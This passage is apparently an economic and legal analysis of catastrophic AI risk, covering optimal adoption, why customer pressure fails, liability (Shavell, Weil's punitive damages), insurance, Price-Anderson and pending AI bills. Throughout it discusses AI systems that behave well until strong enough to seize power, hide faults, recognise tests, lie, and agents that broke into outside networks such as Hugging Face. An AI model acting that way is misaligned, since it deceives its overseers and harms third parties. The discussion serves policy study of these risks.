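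In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, but after a disaster, some industries may be unable to switch back. Society therefore does best to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as years pass without a disaster. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. Higher productivity growth can be a reason to go slower if the damage is large and grows along with productivity.

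Waiting can help us learn whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster in 10% of years. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 8%. We may not be able to learn this way about power-seeking AI. If a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, we would expect ten years without a disaster whether or not the system was dangerous, so the chance would still be 20%.

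Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, looks at a society that counts the death of every living person. Suppose each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* and brings a probability *δ* of killing them all. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

*g* > *δv*.

With *g* at 10% and *δ* at 1%, society should keep using AI until *v* reaches 10. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer because an extra dollar matters less to them. When to stop depends heavily on how fast *v* rises. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, society should use AI for 40 years. There would be about a one-in-three chance that people had died by then, but if they survived, they would be about 55 times as rich. If the value of extra income fades faster, as many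 economists assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

So a careful society might accept some risk, and a developer that does so is not necessarily acting against the public. However, in Jones's calculation the people who might die also receive the income. With an AI developer, the shareholders receive the $50 billion and everyone else bears nearly all the danger.

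*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after AI researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe, gives a much stricter answer. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, developing it would be worthwhile in the paper's main scenario only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. A similar calculation with Jones's value of life and 2% growth without AI gives a limit of roughly 15%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the economists' different assumptions about how bad extinction would be, which no market price can measure.

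The two approaches agree more closely on how much to spend on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk, even if the risk is as low as LeCun estimates. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national output is justified under a wide range of assumptions, without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion a year. The developer with the $50 billion product would make a single payment of at most $10.1 billion to remove its 1% risk.

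### From harm to punishment

Six things had to happen before customers could punish the maker of a faulty space heater. Several of them did not happen in the older cases, and most might not happen with power-seeking AI, though for different reasons.

| Step | Lead, asbestos, PFOA and social media | Power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurs | Built up from early on | May come only once, after years of good behavior |
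| Someone notices | Outside scientists did, often decades late | The system may hide its faults |
| Someone traces it | Almost impossible for lead, easier for PFOA once DuPont handed over its files | Fairly easy, if the developer's records survive |
| Customers can leave | Drivers and students gained little by quitting alone | Refusing to buy protects no one from other people's systems |
| The seller loses income | Little, before courts and regulators acted | There may be nobody left to stop buying |
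| The seller foresees this | DuPont's executives considered the liability and kept polluting | Executives may fear the catastrophe, but not the punishment |

Evidence on whether outsiders could notice the danger in time arrived in the autumn of 2026. In its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behavior. If one did, the company thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also admitted that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

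Reviewers for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

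A corporate customer who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident. Safety that depends on a model's limited abilities will not last if the next model is more capable. The review was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, so the company deserves credit for allowing such criticism to be published.

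METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of what it found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and possibly a safety reason, but the redactions leave customers relying on METR's judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

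Even a developer that searches its own records can miss a serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins by its models missed a fourth case, from January 2026. The search missed it even though the models were not trying to hide what they had done. Staff found the case in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

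The other major difference is that an AI catastrophe could leave no one able to punish the developer. Johns-Manville went bankrupt and DuPont paid more than a billion dollars because victims, courts and customers were still there afterward. In the formula for skipping a safety measure, *R* was the lost business and *F* the legal cost. If a catastrophe kills or disempowers everyone who could impose these losses, *R* and *F* are both zero and have no deterrent value, even if it was clear who was to blame.

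In one respect, AI executives have more reason to prevent harm than DuPont's did. By the time the press began covering PFOA, most of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. If power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe within ten years, many of the executives who released it will still be in their jobs, so they can't leave the problem to their successors.

### Failures that hurt customers first

The most hopeful reply is that small failures will come before large ones and will hurt paying customers. An agent that deletes its owner's files or lies about what it has done is a bad product, and its maker has to fix it. The training that fixes it could also make the agent less likely to seize a stranger's servers. Ben Garfinkel argues that if AI improves gradually, people should see such faults well before they become catastrophic. Carlsmith thinks this could well happen. He can imagine people containing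 worsening failures and responding to each with recalls, new laws and better practices, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

This reply works when the failure that annoys customers and the failure that endangers everyone have the same cause, and the repair removes that cause. Carlsmith worries that the repair might remove only the symptom. A model penalized for lying may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. Customers would be equally pleased either way. Suppose complaints about dishonest agents fall from 1,000 a month to ten. The developer may have fixed 99% of the problem, or newer models may have become better at judging what their owners will notice. Sales figures would look the same in both cases, so the reply depends on having a way to check a model's goals as well as its behavior.

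### Founders who fear for themselves

The $100 million in the earlier table probably understates how much decision-makers fear death. Suppose a founder has $20 billion and would gain $1 billion from a release. The extra money would hardly change his life, and he might well refuse to take a 1% chance of dying to get it, even if the release looked like a good deal for the firm. A company run by a few such people could be much more careful than you would expect from its balance sheet.

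But fear of dying deters the founder only if he believes the 1% risk is real and that refusing would prevent it. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would take the same risk anyway, refusing lowers his own chance of dying by only 0.1 percentage points. Fear of dying could even lead a purely selfish founder to go ahead, if he expects AI to find cures that would raise his chance of surviving the next 20 years by more than the added risk lowers it.

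Statements by insiders suggest that fear of catastrophe does not reliably stop people from building AI. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Carl Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). This shows that a company can employ senior people who hold such beliefs and continue to build more capable models. It doesn't show that Hubinger is careless about his own life, since he may reasonably think that his work makes extinction less likely. Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress or kill other people.

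Anthropic's legal structure could also lead it to consider harm to outsiders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The company's leaders could therefore turn down the $50 billion without investors removing them. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that balance, so the structure protects outsiders to the extent that the founders and trustees want it to.

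### Drug makers and other races that stayed safe

Competition doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point out that drug companies race to be first with a new medicine without selling increasingly dangerous drugs, because market forces, liability and regulation keep standards up. Carlsmith accepts the point and warns against trusting abstract models of races too much.

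Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also say that rivals are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, share the gains from cooperating, and would all be hurt by a disaster. The last condition seems to hold for AI companies. Barbara Ortutay reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could affect its own business, even if its models did not cause it. This gives companies a reason to monitor their competitors.

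Although the drug example is good evidence that a race can stay safe, it does little to show that market pressure alone will keep it safe. Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without first showing the government that it was safe. The law changed after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Market discipline works best when a product harms its own customers quickly, as this one did, but the country still needed a law.

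Regulators may also learn less from testing an AI model than from a drug trial, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, while a pill affects a patient's liver the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. Even if AI were regulated under the same laws as drugs, regulators might still approve dangerous products.

### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption that one release could kill everyone. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations adapt slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that organizations will hand over important decisions gradually, as AI proves reliable. If they are right, no single developer is in a position to risk eight billion lives. The harms would be closer in size to those from an oil spill or a faulty car, and the developer could bear a much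 larger share of them.

If they are right about this, most of the gap between $10.1 billion and $800 trillion disappears. Their doubts about whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction do less to close it. If the true risk is one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the assumed 1%, the public's expected loss is still $800 billion, or 16 times what the developer earns, while the developer's own expected loss is about $10 million.

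Slow adoption also protects people only in fields where AI actually spreads slowly. A hospital may take years to let an AI system prescribe drugs, which gives everyone time to learn. An AI developer faces far fewer obstacles to using a new model in its own research. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. OpenAI's agents also reached Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided how much to trust them.

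## Liability, insurance and regulation as ways to make developers pay for outside harm

Customers can't put pressure on a developer over a system that hasn't been sold to them, so the pressure has to come from elsewhere. The law can make the developer pay after an accident, or set conditions it has to meet before building or releasing anything. Insurance combines the two, because the developer pays a premium now for harm that may never happen.

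### Firms that cannot pay

A defendant is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this changes behavior. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he takes only as much care as he would if the harm were $30,000.

Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. An AI developer worth $1 trillion that might do $100 trillion of harm is in the same position, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the chance of the accident is 1%, the expected harm to the public is $1 trillion, but the firm's expected loss is only $10 billion. The firm may therefore release a system it should never have released, and it may spend too little on making that system safe.

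The type of liability partly determines how much care the firm takes. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires a $7 billion safety program that would cut the chance of the $100 trillion accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Expected payment without the program | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the firm buy it? |
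|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the firm could pay in full | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $500 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, with $1 trillion in assets | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | No |
| Negligence, with $1 trillion in assets | $10 billion | 0 | $10 billion | Yes |

Negligence works better here because a firm that takes enough care is not liable. But the court has to know that the program was necessary, and experts still disagree about which precautions make an advanced AI system safe. A firm that takes every required precaution also pays nothing for the 0.5% risk that remains, so it may release a system that is too dangerous.

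Larger firms would reduce this problem but not solve it, because no company has $100 trillion. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no court to make even the richest developer pay.

### Charging small accidents for large risks

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil tries to get around both limits. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to charge developers for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that its developer can pay for.

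*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, identifies two obstacles in current American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Weil would remove the first obstacle by applying strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already makes people pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions.

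In a simple version of the calculation, let *a* be the chance of a smaller accident, *D* the damage it would do, and *U* the expected harm from a catastrophe that nobody could compensate. If the smaller accident happens, the court awards *D* plus punitive damages of *U*/*a*. Before the release, the developer therefore expects to pay

*a*(*D* + *U*/*a*) = *aD* + *U*,

which is the whole expected harm.

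Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital network and doing $50 million of damage. Releasing it also creates a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected loss from that second risk is $800 million. If the break-in happens, the court orders the developer to pay $50 million in compensation and $8 billion in punitive damages.

| | Compensation only | With Weil's punitive damages |
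|---|---|---|
| Payment if the break-in happens | $50 million | $8.05 billion |
| Expected payment before release | $5 million | $805 million |
| Saving from monitoring that halves both risks | $2.5 million | about $400 million |

If the monitoring costs $100 million, the developer buys it only in the second case.

The punitive award in this example is 160 times the compensation. In the Exxon Valdez case, the Supreme Court allowed a ratio of at most one to one under maritime law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that the Constitution would rarely permit a ratio of ten to one or more. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which might help Weil. Even so, an award this large would be hard to defend on appeal.

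The developer's assets still limit what it can pay. The release discussed earlier would earn a $1 trillion firm $50 billion and bring a 1% chance of killing everyone. Under the formula, punitive damages would be $8,000 trillion, but the firm can lose only $1 trillion. If a smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening first, the firm expects to lose $100 billion in court and cancels the release. If that chance is only 1%, it expects to lose $10 billion in court, plus the roughly $10 billion that it and its decision-makers already stood to lose in a catastrophe, and goes ahead. The proposal can therefore stop a release whose full cost the firm could never pay, provided that a smaller accident is likely enough to come first, which in this example means a chance of at least about 4%.

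### What could go wrong with Weil's proposal

A misaligned system might cause no smaller accidents. If it behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed, *a* is close to zero, and so is the expected payment. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of system. Weil's proposal does more about clumsy systems that give some warning, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Judges or juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert puts the risk at one in 100 million and another at one in a million, the punitive damages in the hospital example would be $8 billion by the first estimate and $800 billion by the second. Regulators have to judge the same risk, but they can sometimes ask for more evidence without choosing an exact number.

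The cheapest way to prevent small accidents may also do nothing about large ones. A developer could stop its agent from breaking into hospital systems by blocking the hospitals' web addresses, without changing the agent's goals. Weil accepts that liability could give companies "strong incentives to eliminate warning shots" without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Blocking addresses might halve break-ins without changing the risk of catastrophe, while retraining the agent might halve both. Weil would have the court put heavy weight on how closely the two risks move together. This is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure well.

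Large damages could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Under Weil's rule, Anthropic's search of its own test records for break-ins might have cost it billions of dollars. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for hiding them, would reduce the temptation to stay quiet, but the authorities would still need a way to find unreported incidents.

Finally, somebody has to sue. Hugging Face decided not to, although the prospect of an $8 billion award might have changed its mind.

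### What insurance could add

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. Many governments therefore require drivers to buy insurance, and they could require it of AI developers too.

Suppose a developer has to carry $10 billion of coverage, and an insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 0.5% a year. The fair premium is $50 million a year. If better monitoring would reduce the chance to 0.3%, the premium falls to $30 million, so the developer saves $20 million a year even if no accident happens. In 1984, DuPont's executives could discount a lawsuit that was decades away, but an insurance premium would have been due that year.

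Compulsory liability insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that it tends to improve safety if insurers can observe precautions and to weaken it if they can't. His 1986 paper gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of coverage. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may save money on training, since the insurer will pay for any accident. Without insurance, the utility would risk losing its own $200 million. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

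AI insurers would have trouble observing developers' precautions. To judge Anthropic's monitoring, for example, they would need to see at least the unpublished examples that METR's reviewers saw, and they would need the expertise to interpret them.

### How America insured nuclear plants

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear plant might have, and companies did not want to build plants without coverage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required each operator to buy $60 million of private insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

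Since then, the industry has taken over the government's share. An operator now buys $500 million of private coverage for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. For a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress renewed the system in 2024, extending it to 2065.

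The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A much worse accident would use up the fund. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly twelve times what the American system could pay.

Price-Anderson was therefore better at getting plants built and victims paid than at making operators bear the full risk. A limit on liability works like a subsidy, and the subsidy grows with the size of the worst possible accident. But because operators pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect and rate plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

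A similar fund could give AI developers a reason to inspect one another. If five developers each promised $20 billion, the fund would have $100 billion for victims. That would cover a large accident, but only a thousandth of a $100 trillion one. Capping liability at that amount would make the most dangerous releases cheaper for their developers.

### Insurers back away from AI

Some insurers have tried to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

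An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford to pay $400 million or $500 million to one company whose AI agent made a mistake, but could not afford 10,000 simultaneous losses caused by one developer's mistake. Insurers usually rely on only a few customers having large losses in the same year, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a fault in it could affect them all at once.

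An AI exclusion may put little pressure on a developer, because the business that bought the AI loses the coverage. Insurers' refusal to insure workers put similarly little pressure on asbestos makers. If the law required developers to have insurance, a developer that no insurer would accept could not release its model. By February 2026, Weil was proposing insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). No American federal law requires this yet.

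### Attempts to change liability law

American legislators have found liability rules harder to pass than transparency rules. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have let the state sue developers over severe harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on making companies publish their safety plans and less on liability. California did pass a safety law in 2025, but Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up liability provisions. A separate California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but it doesn't make developers strictly liable.

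Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a chatbot much as they would over a defective toy car. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley emphasized parents and consumers, who already have some power as customers.

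Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would address harm to outsiders more directly, by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

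### Rules that apply before the harm

Regulation does not depend on a firm having enough money to pay afterward, or on anyone surviving to sue. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating a model itself, restricting its sale or fining its developer.

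In the United States, three proposals pending in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | What it would require | What would change for the developer | Main weakness |
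|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and possible loss of European sales | May not cover research before a model goes on sale |
| **FRONTIER Act** (revised bill) | Checks by independent organizations | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (bill) | Government approval before release | No sales until the model is approved | A release license alone does not make internal tests safe |
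| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and safety standards | Blocked releases, civil penalties and liability to outsiders | Most measures would start after 18 months |

A fine can give a company reason to buy safety measures, but it may not stop the company from selling a very profitable dangerous product. For a company that faces a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion, monitoring that costs $100 million is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the full fine by about seven percentage points. But if a dangerous product would earn $50 billion, the company would still make $48.5 billion after the fine. Being denied a license to sell in Europe might cost it more, though it could still sell the product elsewhere.

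A licensing requirement makes the $50 billion depend on approval, so the company has a reason to spend $100 million, or even $10 billion, on monitoring if the regulator requires it. The regulator does not have to put a dollar value on extinction, but it has to know what evidence to ask for. A model that hides its goals from its developer may also hide them from government testers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out another limit, which is that testing before release depends on the capacity of the agency responsible for it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.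 The SAFE draft relies on government evaluators, while the other two bills rely on independent organizations.

The SAFE draft also comes closest to covering the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally, as well as before they sell them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work. Because these rules would apply to every developer under American law, a company that slowed down would have less reason to fear that an American rival would take the same risk instead.

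The sponsors of a draft AI safety bill intend it as a minimum that states can exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, but if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most other provisions would not apply until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

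Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach to releases into law. A statute would be harder for a later president to drop.

Safety rules do not remove the need for liability. Shavell notes that a firm that follows every rule still pays nothing for the harm it causes, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. For the same reason, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. But Weil's proposal takes effect only after a smaller accident, while a license can apply before any accident. Shavell thought the flaws in liability and regulation were a reason to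 combine them, as the SAFE draft does.

### The case against stricter rules

Companies may shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, as DuPont did with the law on toxic chemicals. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. If so, a weak law could be worse than none, especially if passing it also led Congress to think the problem was solved.

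Strict rules can also benefit large companies. OpenAI once called for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A $20 million review is a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a startup. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 varied its requirements with a developer's size to avoid this problem, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company's model could also be dangerous.

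Reviewing a product before release also delays its benefits. By the earlier estimate, a product that earns its developer $50 billion is worth about $2.3 trillion to society. If those benefits come evenly over ten years, a review that delays release by six months loses about $115 billion of them. At $10 million per life, the review makes up for that loss if it lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 700,000. If the worst plausible accident would kill a million people, the review has to lower the chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. People who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology therefore have good reason to want lighter rules.

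Foreign competitors are the hardest problem. The EU's rules cover any company that sells its models in Europe, wherever it is based, but can do little about a company that doesn't. American courts could order a foreign developer to pay and then fail to collect, as European regulators have with Clearview. Blocking an American system with a 1% chance of causing extinction is worth far more than the product, even if there is a 50% chance that a foreign rival would release an equally dangerous system instead. But if the rival would be less careful than the American company, the block could increase the danger, and only an agreement that included the rival's government would solve the problem.
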